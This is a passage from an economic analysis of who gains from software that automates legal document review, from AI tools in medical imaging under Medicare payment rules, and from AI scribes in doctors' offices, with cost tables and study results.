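Legal uncertainty was one obstacle, and court approval did not remove all of it. The parties could still spend money arguing about the training, the cutoff and the sample. RAND also expected resistance from outside law firms, which stood to lose a traditional source of revenue. It did not measure the effect of that resistance, but the firms had a strong incentive to resist, because they received 70 percent of the money spent in the cases it studied.

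Many lawsuits were also too small for the method to save money. In the example, the senior lawyer's training and sampling cost $43,200 before the vendor's fee, while contract attorneys could read all of a 20,000-document collection for $40,000. RAND recommended the method mainly for cases at least as large as the ones it had studied.

Most lawyers also weren't reading everything to begin with. They searched for keywords and read the results. If keywords cut the million documents to 300,000, reading those costs $600,000, and ranking the whole collection saves the client about $257,000 instead of $1.66 million. Keyword searches can miss many relevant documents. In a 1985 study that Landow's brief cites, lawyers believed they were finding most of them but found only about 20 percent. However, when a better method finds more, the opposing side often benefits most, while the client pays for the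 search.

By 2020, many firms used the software for large reviews, and Keeling and colleagues described it as surging in popularity. They were specialists in electronic discovery, so their own habits are weak evidence of how often ordinary litigators used it before generative AI reached the market.

### Who gained

The identity from the first section gives the following split for the example, assuming that contract attorneys earn $30 an hour, the senior lawyer costs the firm $150 an hour, and the firm passes on the vendor's $100,000 charge without a markup. The vendor's real cost for the whole project is k.

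| Share of the gain | One million documents |
|---|---|
| Payer (the client) | $1,656,800 |
| Vendor | $100,000 − k |
| Practitioners | $0 |
| Intermediaries (law firm and agency) | −$1,233,000 |
| **Total gain** | **$523,800 − k** |

The client saves $100 for each hour of review no longer needed, more than three times the $30 the reviewer earned. The intermediaries lose the $70 difference. The table overstates their loss, since part of that money paid for desks, computers and supervisors they no longer need. A firm could also use the saving to win clients from competitors, or raise its rates for other work.

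Some clients were already moving their spending on document review away from their law firms before they used review software. RAND found that companies were choosing vendors and specialised firms themselves for first-pass review, work they had once left to outside counsel. A law firm has much less chance to mark up review that its client can buy separately.

Vendors had a more secure position than the table suggests. They commonly charge by the gigabyte, once to process the files and then monthly to host them, so they earn money even on documents that nobody reads. In RAND's cases, vendors did nearly all the processing and most of the collection. But RAND gathered its figures before technology-assisted review became common, so the figures don't show how much vendors later charged for it or whether competition lowered the price.

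The zero for practitioners needs the most caution. It means hourly pay stays the same, and the identity assumes the time saved is worth as much elsewhere. In the example, contract attorneys lose 18,000 hours of work and $540,000 in pay. They lose little overall if they quickly find other work at $30 an hour, but otherwise they bear a loss that the table leaves out.

There is little evidence of what happened to contract attorneys. In 2012, RAND thought that pay for American project attorneys might already have hit bottom. Lawyers in India and the Philippines were much cheaper, but RAND thought that problems with security, supervision and privilege might rule them out for most lawsuits. Lola's $25 and Henig's $35 are from the same year, so they can't show a trend. The Posse List, a job site for contract attorneys, had more than 14,000 of them looking for work around 2014. It later said that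 the need for large numbers of reviewers had dwindled as the technology improved, while demand for technical expertise had grown. That is one site's impression, and cheaper overseas labour would also have reduced the need for American reviewers.

### Lola and the machine test

American employers normally have to pay time and a half after 40 hours a week, but licensed lawyers who are practising law are exempt. Lola argued in his suit that he was not practising law. He said he only checked documents for search terms, sorted them into categories that Skadden had chosen, and sometimes blacked out passages according to set rules.

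A trial judge dismissed the case. In July 2015 a federal appeals court revived it, holding that the practice of law in North Carolina, where Lola worked, requires at least some independent legal judgment. Both sides had agreed at the hearing that a person who only does tasks a machine could do entirely is not practising law. If Lola's description of his work was true, he had "provided services that a machine could have provided". The court was deciding only whether the suit could proceed, so it did not rule on whether his description was accurate.

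The case never went to trial. In September the trial judge declined, for the time being, to drop Skadden from the case as a possible joint employer, according to Law360's *Lola v. Skadden, Arps, Meagher, Slate & Flom LLP et al*. In December the staffing agency agreed to pay $75,000 to settle the claims of Lola and two colleagues. The settlement left the main legal questions open, as reported in ABA Journal's *Skadden, staffing agency OK payment of $75K to doc-review lawyer trio*.

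Two weeks later, another judge in New York, Ronnie Abrams, ruled against Henig. She had evidence of what his work involved, as well as the complaint. Henig had marked 1,845 documents as privileged and had sometimes questioned whether a privilege applied. He had also marked 2,835 as outside the request, and nobody reviewed most of those again. Abrams accepted that the work was rote but held that it was still the practice of law, so Henig was not entitled to overtime.

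Lola's overtime premium would have been $12.50 for each hour above 40, or $62.50 to $187.50 a week, which is 6 to 14 percent of his pay. A general rule in favour of reviewers might have raised their pay by less, because agencies could have avoided the premium by hiring more people for 40 hours each. The rule would also have made software slightly more attractive on urgent projects with long weeks.

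Henig needed a law licence to get the job, but holding it meant he had no right to overtime. To win his case, he would have had to show that the work needed no legal judgment, which would also have been an argument for giving it to cheaper workers without a licence. Simon, Lindsay and colleagues (2018) considered how the machine test could affect lawyers' monopoly over legal work. Taken literally, the test would shrink that monopoly each time software became able to do another task by itself.

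### More documents

A lower cost per document may not reduce the client's bill if the collection grows. In the example, ranking cuts the cost from $2.00 a document to 34 cents. If the collection grew to 5.8 million documents and everything else scaled with it, the client would again pay $2 million.

Discovery law makes it likely that requests will grow somewhat as review gets cheaper. Federal rules require judges to limit discovery when its burden or expense outweighs its likely benefit. A company that can search a million emails for $340,000 has a weaker objection than one that would have to pay $2 million, so its opponent can reasonably ask for more.

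Most of what companies hand over in litigation is never used. The *Litigation Cost Survey of Major Companies* (2010), by Lawyers for Civil Justice and others, found that in major cases that went to trial in 2008, companies produced nearly five million pages on average and the parties marked only 4,772 as exhibits, about one in a thousand. Fewer than a fifth of the 200 large companies surveyed replied, and those with the worst experiences may have been the most eager to reply.

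Landow had about two million documents in 2012, the defendant in Da Silva Moore had three million emails, and the case that Keeling and colleagues studied had more than ten million documents. Three large lawsuits are too few to measure growth, but they are so big that a client would hardly have paid lawyers to read everything. If a client would otherwise have used keyword searches or settled, the software may mainly have provided a more thorough search at a similar price. Measuring how much clients saved would require repeating RAND's study with similar companies and cases and comparing the total bills.

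## AI in medical imaging and what Medicare pays, 2018 to 2026

Medicare stopped paying separately for mammography CAD just as new imaging software was reaching hospitals. The developers of this software trained neural networks on large collections of scans instead of programming the signs of disease by hand. Some of the new tools mark possible tumours, as CAD did. Others move urgent scans to the front of the queue, take measurements that radiologists have no time to take, or draft the report. Few clearly matched an item on Medicare's price list.

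### Where the money comes from

Medicare pays a hospital a fixed sum for an inpatient stay, based mainly on the patient's diagnosis and treatment. New technology can raise the hospital's costs before Medicare adjusts that sum, so Medicare sometimes grants a temporary add-on, usually for two or three years. In 2020 Viz.ai's stroke software, which alerts specialists when a CT scan suggests a blocked artery in the brain, became the first AI product to get one, worth up to $1,040 a patient.

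Later Medicare add-on payments can be much smaller. In August 2026 the vendor Aidoc announced an add-on payment for software that checks body CT scans for a range of urgent conditions (Imaging Technology News, *CMS to Reimburse AI Triage Solution Built on CT Diagnostic Foundation Model*, 2026). The American College of Radiology lists a maximum of $137.53 per case for the fiscal year that began in October 2026.

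These add-ons cover at most 65 percent of a technology's cost, so $137.53 implies a cost of about $212 a case. A hospital that paid $212 would lose at least $74 a case. But vendors often sell such software by subscription. At $100,000 a year, a hospital with 500 eligible patients spends $200 on each, while one with 2,000 spends $50 and could make a profit. The hospital collects the add-on only if the whole stay costs more than Medicare's standard payment. The radiologist who reads the scan gets the usual fee either way.

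Software can also get its own billing code. Coronary plaque analysis, which uses a CT scan of the heart to measure the buildup of fatty and calcified material in the arteries, has had a permanent code since January 2026. Medicare's rate for it is just over $1,000, including about $200 that comes from the patient or a supplementary insurer. The hospital or practice that bills for the analysis collects the fee and pays the vendor out of it.

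This is far more than the fee for CAD, which never reached $20, and about 25 times what Medicare pays for a physician's work in reading an MR angiogram of the head, a scan of the blood vessels. A high price can be reasonable if the result prevents heart attacks or spares patients an invasive test, but the fee doesn't depend on saving anyone's time, because the analysis is an additional service. The provider has about $100 left for its own costs if the vendor charges $900, and about $400 if the vendor charges $600. Competition among vendors would therefore help hospitals first, and Medicare only when it next revised the price.

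Some products with a code do less well. One example is software that can diagnose diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina without an eye doctor. The committee that advises Medicare on physician fees recommended counting $25 per use for the AI analysis as a direct cost of the service. CMS refused, and in the rule for 2022 it copied the values of an existing service instead, according to the law firm WSGR. The fee schedule had no good way to pay for an interpretation made by software instead of a physician.

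Some providers charge patients directly for AI. RadNet, a large American chain of imaging centres, offers women an AI review of their mammogram for $40 out of pocket. Insurers have little reason to cover it, because the price of a mammogram already includes computer-aided detection (CAD). RadNet owns DeepHealth, which develops the software, so it does not have to share the $40 with an outside supplier. In 2025 it also bought iCAD, an older CAD company.

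If four women in ten accepted a $40 AI review, an average American facility with 4,600 mammograms a year would collect $73,600. Medicare's last separate CAD fee, $7, would have brought in $32,200 if every patient had been on Medicare. The insurer pays nothing extra for the AI review, though it may pay for more tests if the software raises the recall rate. Women must decide whether the review is worth $40 with little way to judge its accuracy, and those who can't afford it go without.

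The last possibility is no separate payment, which leaves a hospital or radiology group to recover the price of the software through faster work or some other benefit. Huang and colleagues tested a system that drafts reports on X-ray images at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago (*JAMA Network Open*, 2025). They compared about 12,000 images read with the drafts and the same number read without them. Documentation took an average of 159.8 seconds with the drafts and 189.2 seconds without them, and reviewers of a sample found no loss of accuracy. The images were not randomly assigned, so part of the difference may have had other causes.

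At $3 a minute for a radiologist's time, the 29.4 seconds saved are worth $1.47. A buyer that cared only about time would pay no more than that per image. A radiology group paid by the scan could read 18 percent more X-rays in the same hours and keep the extra fees, if there were enough X-rays to read. If the radiologists are on salary, the hospital can collect those fees by raising their workload.

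| Example | Price per use | Who pays | Who collects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT triage for inpatients | Up to $137.53 | Medicare | Hospital, which pays the vendor |
| Coronary plaque analysis | Just over $1,000 | Medicare and the patient | Hospital or practice, which pays the vendor |
| AI review of a mammogram | $40 | Patient | Imaging chain that owns the vendor |
| Drafted X-ray report | $0 (time saved worth $1.47) | Nobody separately | Radiology group or hospital, through extra output |

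The prices in the table show what American payment rules encourage developers to build, though they don't fairly measure what each product is worth, because the products do different things. A product that adds a billable measurement can earn hundreds of dollars a scan, while one that saves a sixth of a radiologist's time on an X-ray competes for a dollar or two.

### Sweden's second reader

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram, so an AI system that makes the second reading unnecessary for most women can save a lot of time. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested this on nearly 106,000 women at four sites in southern Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022.

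The researchers randomly assigned half the women to ordinary double reading. For the other half, software called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score and, on higher-risk examinations, the software's marks, but they still decided whom to recall.

Hernström and colleagues reported the effect on workload and detection in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025.

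| | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| False alarms | 1.5% | 1.4% |

Radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings and found 29 percent more cancers. The researchers counted readings, not minutes, and the time spent probably fell by less than 44 percent because the high-risk examinations probably took longer than average.

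Of the 76 additional cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 in situ. The old dispute about CAD and DCIS applies to the in situ cases. A better test of a screening method is the number of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between one screening and the next, since many of those tumours grow fast or were missed. Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026 that there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 35 percent fewer with AI to 18 percent more, so AI-supported screening met the trial's standard for being no worse than double reading but was not shown to be better. Sensitivity was 80.5 percent with AI and 73.8 percent without, and specificity was 98.5 percent in both groups.

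This is much stronger evidence than American practices had when they adopted CAD. But it comes from one AI product in one part of one country, where radiologists were used to reading in pairs. It also does not show whether fewer women will die of breast cancer.

At 50 readings an hour, a radiologist would need about 970 hours to do the 48,444 readings avoided. If that time cost $100 an hour, the saving would be $1.83 for each woman screened with AI. The health service would save money on reading only if the software cost less than that per woman, though it might pay more because additional cancers were found.

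Sweden's regions run the health service, pay for it mainly out of taxes and employ most hospital doctors on salary. When a region's own radiologists read its mammograms, the payer and the intermediary are the same organisation. The payer benefits without having to cut a fee per reading, and radiologists don't lose income when they read less. The region gets the freed hours and can use them for women who need biopsies or for other patients waiting for scans. Because radiologists are scarce, taxpayers are more likely to see shorter queues than lower taxes. Some regions hire private companies to do the screening, and a company paid a fixed price per woman would keep the saving until its contract came up for renewal.

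An American practice that copied the Swedish method might save no time, because it usually has only one radiologist read each mammogram already. To eliminate a reading, the AI would have to replace that radiologist. The trial did not test this, and federal rules require a qualified physician to interpret every mammogram. The software could still help American practices find more cancers, but they would be buying it for accuracy, as they did with CAD.

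### A cut for fast and slow alike

When radiologists in the United States work faster, Medicare usually recovers part of the saving only after reviewing the particular service. In 2026, however, it cut work RVUs by 2.5 percent for most services not priced by time, without first reviewing each one. Medicare calls this cut the efficiency adjustment. Office visits, for example, are exempt.

CMS says its method of setting fees has missed gains in efficiency. According to TechTarget, the agency has long relied on survey data from the American Medical Association (AMA). Few physicians answer the surveys, and those who do have an interest in reporting that their work takes a long time. CMS therefore estimated the gains by adding up five years of the allowance for economy-wide productivity growth in its index of medical practice costs, which is about half a percent a year.

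For example, reading an MR angiogram of the head without contrast dye was worth 1.20 work RVUs in 2025, and a 2.5 percent cut makes that 1.17. The American College of Radiology's *Detailed Summary of Radiology Provisions in the 2027 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule* (2026) lists 1.17 as CMS's proposed value for 2027. The dollar amounts in the table are the work RVUs multiplied by the conversion factor. They exclude local price adjustments and the parts of the fee that cover practice costs and malpractice insurance.

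| Year | Work RVUs | Conversion factor | Payment for the physician's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1.20 | $32.35 | $38.82 |
| 2026 | 1.17 | $33.40 | $39.08 |
| 2027 | 1.17 | $32.63 | $38.18 |

The payment rose by 26 cents in the year of the cut because Congress had temporarily raised the conversion factor by 2.5 percent. Without the cut, and without the 0.49 percent increase in the conversion factor that offset it and other changes in work RVUs, the 2026 payment would have been $39.89. Medicare therefore paid 81 cents, or about 2 percent, less for the radiologist's work. It saved little overall, because the money went into the fees for other services.

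Suppose a tool shortened this reading by 15.5 percent, as the drafting software did for X-rays. The 2 percent cut would return about an eighth of the saving to the payer. A radiologist without the tool would lose the same 81 cents and have no saving to offset it. Because the fee falls either way, the adjustment doesn't discourage anyone from buying time-saving tools. If anything, it makes such tools more attractive to a practice with a shrinking margin.

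The American College of Radiology expected the opposite. It argued that across-the-board cuts undervalue radiologists' expertise, could limit patients' access to timely scans and may discourage the adoption of new technology. Cuts could discourage adoption by a practice that needs cash to buy equipment or expects every improvement to lead to another cut. Nicola, who chairs the College's economics commission, welcomed the higher conversion factor for 2026 but worried about practices' long-term margins.

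The AMA also opposed the adjustment, and surgeons had evidence against its central assumption. In a 2025 study of 1.7 million operations, Childers and colleagues found that operations took about 3 percent longer in 2023 than in 2019. Patients may have been sicker, and operations differ from scans, but a figure from the whole economy doesn't reflect such differences, so it will be too high for some services and too low for others. The case for using it is that the surveys are also unreliable and physicians rarely ask for lower fees.

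Coffta says in *Medicare updates 2026* that lobbying had no effect on the cut. A larger change that year was a revision of how Medicare pays for practice costs. The American Medical Association calculated that the revision would lower payments for physicians' services in hospitals and other facilities by 7 percent overall and raise them by 4 percent elsewhere.

CMS can also take back much more than 2.5 percent when it reviews an individual service. For 2027, it reviewed the ultrasound-guided injection of foam into varicose veins. The procedure had come to take less time, but the advisory committee recommended keeping its value at 2.93 work RVUs. CMS proposed 2.62, nearly 11 percent less, because it saw no evidence that the work had become more intense. It also proposed 1.77 work RVUs for a new combined angiogram of the head and neck. The two readings would be worth 2.34 if a radiologist billed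 them separately, so the combined code would pay about $19 less for the physician's work.

The next efficiency adjustment is due in 2029. If CMS cut 2.5 percent every three years, the head angiogram's 1.20 work RVUs would fall to 1.08 after the 2035 cut, a drop of almost 10 percent. A radiologist who saves 15 percent of the time on every reading would still earn more work RVUs per hour than before.

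### What the 2027 rules change

The final physician fee rule of November 2026 lowers the conversion factor by 2.31 percent, which reduces the radiologist's payment for the head angiogram by 90 cents. This reduction is larger than the one from the efficiency adjustment and is unrelated to how fast anyone works. *Medicare finalizes physician pay cut for 2027* (Halleman, 2026) reports that providers said the lower rates would further destabilise the sector.

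Radiology may lose less than the headline suggests. In July CMS estimated that its proposed changes in RVUs would raise the specialty's payments by 2 percent, before accounting for the lower conversion factor. But according to Kent's *The 2027 physician fee schedule final rule*, the adjustment that keeps total spending level went from an increase of 0.53 percent in the July proposal to a cut of 0.12 percent in the November final rule.

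Paying for software is harder. CMS has acknowledged that algorithms and AI are "not well accounted for" in its method for calculating practice costs, according to Sidley's *Global Life Sciences Update* (2025). The method relies largely on surveys from the late 2000s, and its categories of staff, supplies and equipment don't fit well with a fee charged each time a program runs. The other main part of Medicare's fee pays for physicians' work, which the most capable software replaces.

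In July 2026 CMS proposed a payment category called Software as a Medical Service, for programs that analyse a patient's data to support a medical decision. It would contain 36 existing billing codes, including those for retinal analysis, measurements from brain scans and estimates of blood flow in the heart's arteries. Hospital outpatient departments would receive a separate payment for each service, with no discount when they bill several together, though CMS asked whether it should apply one.

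As WSGR points out, Medicare already pays for most of these services, so the proposal mainly changes how it classifies and prices them. CMS would move 21 codes into temporary price bands for new technology while it works on a permanent method. Reed Smith's *CMS proposes an interim payment policy for software as a medical service* (2026) notes that CMS calls this an interim policy. Hospitals would at least know they could bill separately for the software, which is what made CAD attractive to American practices. The risk, as with CAD, is that a separate fee rewards use of the software whether or not the result helps the patient.

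In its more modest proposal for physicians' offices, CMS adopted the new name, asked for ideas about a consistent method across settings, and left Medicare's regional contractors to price programs that reanalyse existing laboratory data, such as genetic sequences or digital images of tissue. CMS reasoned that running an algorithm on data a laboratory has already produced doesn't require a certified laboratory. If it applied that view widely, laboratories could lose their exclusive claim to the fee, and a software company would have one less licensed intermediary to share it with.

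CMS also asked clinicians whether they use the time AI saves them to see more patients, manage care between visits, catch up on administration or do something else. The answers would help CMS decide whether the current fee for a visit is still appropriate, so doctors whose visits now take less time have a financial reason to be careful about how they answer.

The Health Tech Investment Act, a bill still in committee in July 2026, would require Medicare to assign services based on FDA-cleared algorithms to new-technology price bands, using costs reported by the manufacturer, and keep them there for at least five years. That would give investors predictable revenue. But the cost of running software usually falls as more people use it, and vendors and hospitals, rather than Medicare, would keep most of the savings during that period.

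### Paying for the care instead of the tool

Medicare could avoid pricing software by paying only for the care. A scan, or a month of managing someone's blood pressure, would have one price whether a person or a program did most of the work. Providers would buy software out of that payment, so they would choose products that save more than they cost. Mammography came close to this when CAD's separate fee ended. But providers would have little financial reason to buy software that finds more disease without saving time. They would also keep any savings unless someone later lowered the price.

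PHTI's July 2026 report tries to deal with both problems. The participants in its workshop agreed on three principles for paying for clinical AI:

- Payment should lower the total cost of care for a group of patients over the long term, while keeping their health the same or improving it.
- Payment should depend on results, with safeguards such as withholding part of the money until the results are in.
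- Prices should start high enough to encourage adoption, then fall as use grows and running costs decline.

Suppose a program costs $1 to run and replaces a clinician's check that costs Medicare $30. If Medicare pays $30 for the program, the developer makes $29 and Medicare saves nothing. If the price then drops to $5, the developer still makes $4 and Medicare saves $25 each time. It is hard to choose how fast to lower the price, because developers won't invest if it falls too early, and Medicare loses several years of savings if it falls too late. The workshop's participants also warned that providers might respond to a low price by avoiding AI or moving to more profitable services.

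PHTI used high blood pressure as its test case. Assistive AI monitors readings from home and suggests dose changes, which a clinician has to approve. One clinician at the workshop complained that such tools create more work between visits, taking time that could be spent on billable visits. Autonomous AI would make most adjustments itself. A programme at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital system, has already moved partly in this direction by having unlicensed staff follow an algorithm under a pharmacist's supervision. The programme helped patients reach their blood pressure goals, but the hospital system had trouble expanding it, partly because it had no lasting source of payment.

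Medicare's ACCESS model began in July 2026 and will run for ten years. It covers long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, chronic pain and depression. More than 150 organisations have joined. Technology companies can enrol and be paid directly, instead of selling software to a clinic that bills Medicare, though each participant must appoint a physician to oversee care. Medicare pays half upfront and withholds the rest until it sees whether patients' health has improved. The model does not require AI, but the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI) expects its low payment rates to favour companies that automate heavily.

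Suppose the rate is $360 a year per patient. A company gets $180 at the start and another $180 if all its patients meet their targets.

| Cost of care per patient | Profit if all targets are met | Profit if none are met |
|---|---|---|
| $250, mostly staff | $110 | −$70 |
| $60, mostly software | $300 | $120 |

The company that relies on staff has to get results to survive, but the automated one makes money even if it achieves nothing. Withholding half the payment is therefore a weaker safeguard against cheap, useless care than it first appears. To prevent such care, Medicare would have to remove companies with poor results or lower the upfront payment. However, setting a low rate from the beginning does give Medicare its share of the expected saving without waiting for a review.

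Whether Medicare saves money overall depends on what it would have spent on the patients without the model. If they would otherwise have had frequent visits or a stroke, paying $360 costs Medicare less. If they would have had no additional care, the $360 is new spending that has to be justified by better health. It is too early to know which is more common.

Established clinics may find ACCESS hard to join because a participant can't receive other Medicare payments for the patients it enrols. A clinic that also treats those patients for other illnesses would give up that income. PHTI therefore expects most of the AI adoption to come from new companies. Private insurers covering 165 million Americans have pledged to offer something similar by 2028, which would make the market for those companies much larger.

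Medicare still pays for technology at home in the older way, in which a practice bills for remote monitoring that an outside company carries out. CMS had planned to end payment for these third-party services but postponed this until 2029 after protests from the virtual care industry (Vaidya, 2026, *CMS postpones RPM payment halt for 2 years*). For the next two years, a company that monitors blood pressure can therefore choose between taking a share of a practice's monitoring fees and joining ACCESS, where half of its income depends on patients getting better.

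Imaging would be difficult to pay for this way because a scan is one step among many, and years may pass before anyone knows whether an early finding helped. A blood pressure reading, by contrast, shows fairly soon whether treatment is working. PHTI accepts that one-off diagnostic tests will need their own payment model.

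## AI scribes in the doctor's office, 2023 to 2026

An AI scribe listens to a medical visit and drafts the doctor's note. Unlike the imaging products that have their own billing codes, it earns no separate fee, so the buyer has to recover the price by saving the doctor's time or billing more for visits. Physicians spend an average of 2.3 hours on documentation for every eight hours of patient care, according to *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026). Surveys by Doximity, an online network for doctors, suggest that the share of physicians using AI scribes rose from 20 percent in early 2025 to 29 percent a year later, as Harrop (2026) reports for the Medical Group Management Association.

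### From conversation to bill

Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin (2026), in *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare*, describe how one widely used scribe, Abridge, works.

1. The doctor records the visit on a phone or computer, and speech recognition turns the audio into a transcript.
2. A language model drafts a note from the transcript and the patient's earlier records. It covers the patient's history, the examination, and the doctor's assessment and plan.
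3. A second model looks for statements that the transcript doesn't support and corrects or removes them.
4. The doctor checks the draft against the transcript where necessary, edits it and signs it.

Some products also suggest billing codes, but a scribe can change the bill even without that feature, because the note is the doctor's evidence for the charge. American office visits have five levels of complexity. A short, simple visit at level 3 is worth 1.30 work RVUs (Medicare's points for the physician's time and effort), and a long, complex one at level 5 is worth 2.80. At Medicare's 2025 rate of $32.35 a point, the difference is about $49. Healthcare Brew's *The benefits and hidden costs of AI scribes* gives the example of a doctor who discusses a patient's chronic lung disease but forgets to write it down. A scribe would include it, and the visit might then qualify for a higher level.

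A scribe can therefore save time on notes, let the doctor see more patients, or raise coding intensity, which is how complex and expensive a visit is as billed. The accounting identity used so far counts only the time saved as a gain. Extra visits are one use of that time, while higher coding intensity can bring in money even if the doctor saves no time.

### Minutes saved

Lukac and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, randomly assigned 238 physicians at the University of California, Los Angeles, to one of two scribes or to their usual methods for two months. Physicians given Nabla spent 9.5 percent less time on notes than the control group (95 percent confidence interval, 1.8 to 17.2 percent). Those given Microsoft's DAX Copilot spent 1.7 percent less, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. Physicians used the scribes in only about three visits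 out of ten. If Nabla's whole saving came from those visits, it cut the time spent on notes for those visits by about a third.

A second randomised trial introduced a scribe to 66 practitioners in stages. Documentation time fell by 0.36 hours (about 22 minutes) a day, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*.

Rotenstein and colleagues had far more data but did not randomise. They followed 8,581 clinicians at five academic medical centres between 2023 and 2025, and compared changes among the 1,809 who received a scribe with changes among the rest. Clinicians with a scribe spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation per eight scheduled hours with patients, a drop of 10 percent. Their total time in the electronic record fell by only 13 minutes, so they may have used some of the saved time for messages and test results.

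Doctors tend to think AI scribes save them more time than computer logs show. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a study of one medical group, most users reported saving hours a week outside clinic time, but the logs of the heaviest users showed an average saving of 13.6 minutes a day on notes.

### Visits and revenue

The best-known financial study, from the University of California, San Francisco, is *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026). (This is Cynthia Fenton, not the Joshua Fenton who studied CAD.) The study covered 1.2 million visits to 1,565 physicians, 698 of whom adopted a scribe. Adopters had 0.80 more visits and billed 1.81 more RVUs a week than the others. Holmgren and colleagues value the extra RVUs at $3,044 a year, which is 1.81 times 52 weeks times Medicare's 2025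 rate. The paper refers to RVUs, not work RVUs, and the distinction affects how much of the money a physician might receive.

Adopters also billed 0.04 more RVUs per visit. Scribe users in the five-centre study averaged 28 visits a week before adoption, and at that rate the increase comes to about 1.1 RVUs a week. Larger bills per visit may therefore account for more than half of the extra revenue at UCSF, though the confidence interval is consistent with anything from about a third to all of it.

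The five-centre study found a smaller effect of 0.49 more visits a week and $167 a month in extra revenue from office visits at Medicare rates. UCSF was one of the five centres, so the two results are not independent.

Aslim and colleagues report a much larger effect. They studied 1,868 physicians in an academic health network that rolled out Abridge in stages from 2024, comparing those who had access with those still waiting. Access raised output by about 35 work RVUs per physician per month. Visits rose by five to six a month, and visits at levels 4 and 5 rose by about three.

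| Study | Extra output or revenue per clinician | Value per year |
|---|---|---|
| Rotenstein and colleagues | $167 a month, office visits only | $2,008 |
| Holmgren and colleagues | 1.81 RVUs a week | $3,044 |
| Aslim and colleagues | 35 work RVUs a month | $13,587 |

The last figure uses Medicare's 2025 rate and leaves out the part of the fee that covers practice costs, so the full difference is larger.

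### Why the estimates differ

Aslim and colleagues report an increase of about 21 percent, but 35 work RVUs is 15 percent of their stated average of 226.8. The changes in visits also don't explain all 35. Six extra level 5 visits would add 16.8 work RVUs, and moving three more visits from level 3 to level 5 would add 4.5, which leaves about 14 unexplained. Those could come from procedures, visits by new patients (which carry more work RVUs) or something else that changed in the network at the same time. Physicians there made an average of 29 notes a month with the scribe, so to account for the whole increase, each note would have to bring in 1.2 work RVUs, almost as much as an extra level 3 visit.

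The visit counts are closer together. They work out to about two extra visits a month at the five centres, three and a half at UCSF, and five or six in the Abridge network. So most of the disagreement is about how much physicians billed rather than how many patients they saw.

Real differences between the settings probably matter too. Neither the five centres nor UCSF required clinicians to book more patients in return for a scribe. Only about a third of the five centres' adopters used the scribe in at least half of their visits, and these heavier users added one visit a week instead of half a visit. Results may also improve with practice. Harrop describes a study of 220 primary care clinicians in the Midwest whose savings on documentation grew from 7 percent on the first day to 15 percent after 150 days. Their billed work RVUs rose by about 2 percent.

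Selection could bias the estimates in either direction. At four of the five centres, clinicians chose whether to have a scribe, and those keenest to have one may have been planning to see more patients anyway. The network that Aslim and colleagues studied decided when each physician got access and did not announce the dates in advance, which is a better design.

Vendors' figures are at the high end. The Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (2026) cites one hospital system that gained $1,004 per provider per month, or about $12,000 a year, but the figure comes from a report distributed by Suki, which sells the scribe. Customers with disappointing results are less likely to appear in such reports. When the Medical Group Management Association polled practice leaders in May 2026, 46 percent said AI tools had made their providers more productive, and 27 percent said they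 had not.

### Salary or pay per point

Scribe prices vary between health systems, and Doximity offers its scribe free to American doctors. The extra revenue would cover a subscription of up to $254 a month at UCSF and $167 a month at the five centres, not counting the cost of training and technical support.

Suppose the scribe costs $2,400 a year and brings in $3,044, as at UCSF, and half of the extra RVUs are for physician work, as is roughly true of an ordinary office visit. A physician on a fixed salary would earn nothing extra, while one paid $50 per work RVU would earn about $2,350 more a year.

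| Change in yearly income | Salary | Pay per work RVU |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers and patients | −$3,044 | −$3,044 |
| Vendor, before its own costs | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Physician | $0 | $2,350 |
| Health system | $644 | −$1,706 |

The health system makes money only if it pays the physician a salary. If it pays per work RVU, it has $694 left after paying the physician, enough for a scribe that costs up to $58 a month. If the RVUs in the UCSF study were all work RVUs, both the fees and the physician's bonus would be about twice as large, and the system would still lose about $1,000. It also has to staff about 42 more visits a year. Private insurers often pay more than Medicare, which would help the system because the physician's rate per work RVU usually stays the same.

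Contracts often combine the two. According to Aslim and colleagues, physicians typically get a base salary plus a bonus that depends largely on work RVUs. A health system with such contracts has a reason to raise the number of work RVUs physicians need before the bonus starts, or to ask them to share the cost of the subscription.

Insurers and patients get some value for the $3,044 they pay, because the 42 visits provide care that someone wanted. The part of that money that comes from higher billing per visit is harder to justify unless the old bills were too low.

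### Shorter evenings

The $0 figure for the salaried physician excludes free time. Under the accounting identity, more free time at the same pay is a gain, so spending less of the evening on paperwork should count toward the physician's share.

A physician with 24 scheduled patient hours a week for 46 weeks a year would save about 31 hours a year at the rate the five-centre study found, 13.4 minutes per eight scheduled hours. If the physician's time is worth $2 a minute, those hours are worth about $3,700, more than the extra revenue in either of the two smaller estimates. But about 11 of the hours would go to the additional visits if each took half an hour.

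Little of the time saved seems to have been in the evening. Work outside scheduled hours fell by 3.1 minutes per eight patient hours, or about seven hours a year, and the true change could have been zero. *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency* also reports no difference in after-hours documentation, despite a 15.9 percent cut in time on notes. As far as the logs can show, most of what physicians gain is a less hurried working day.

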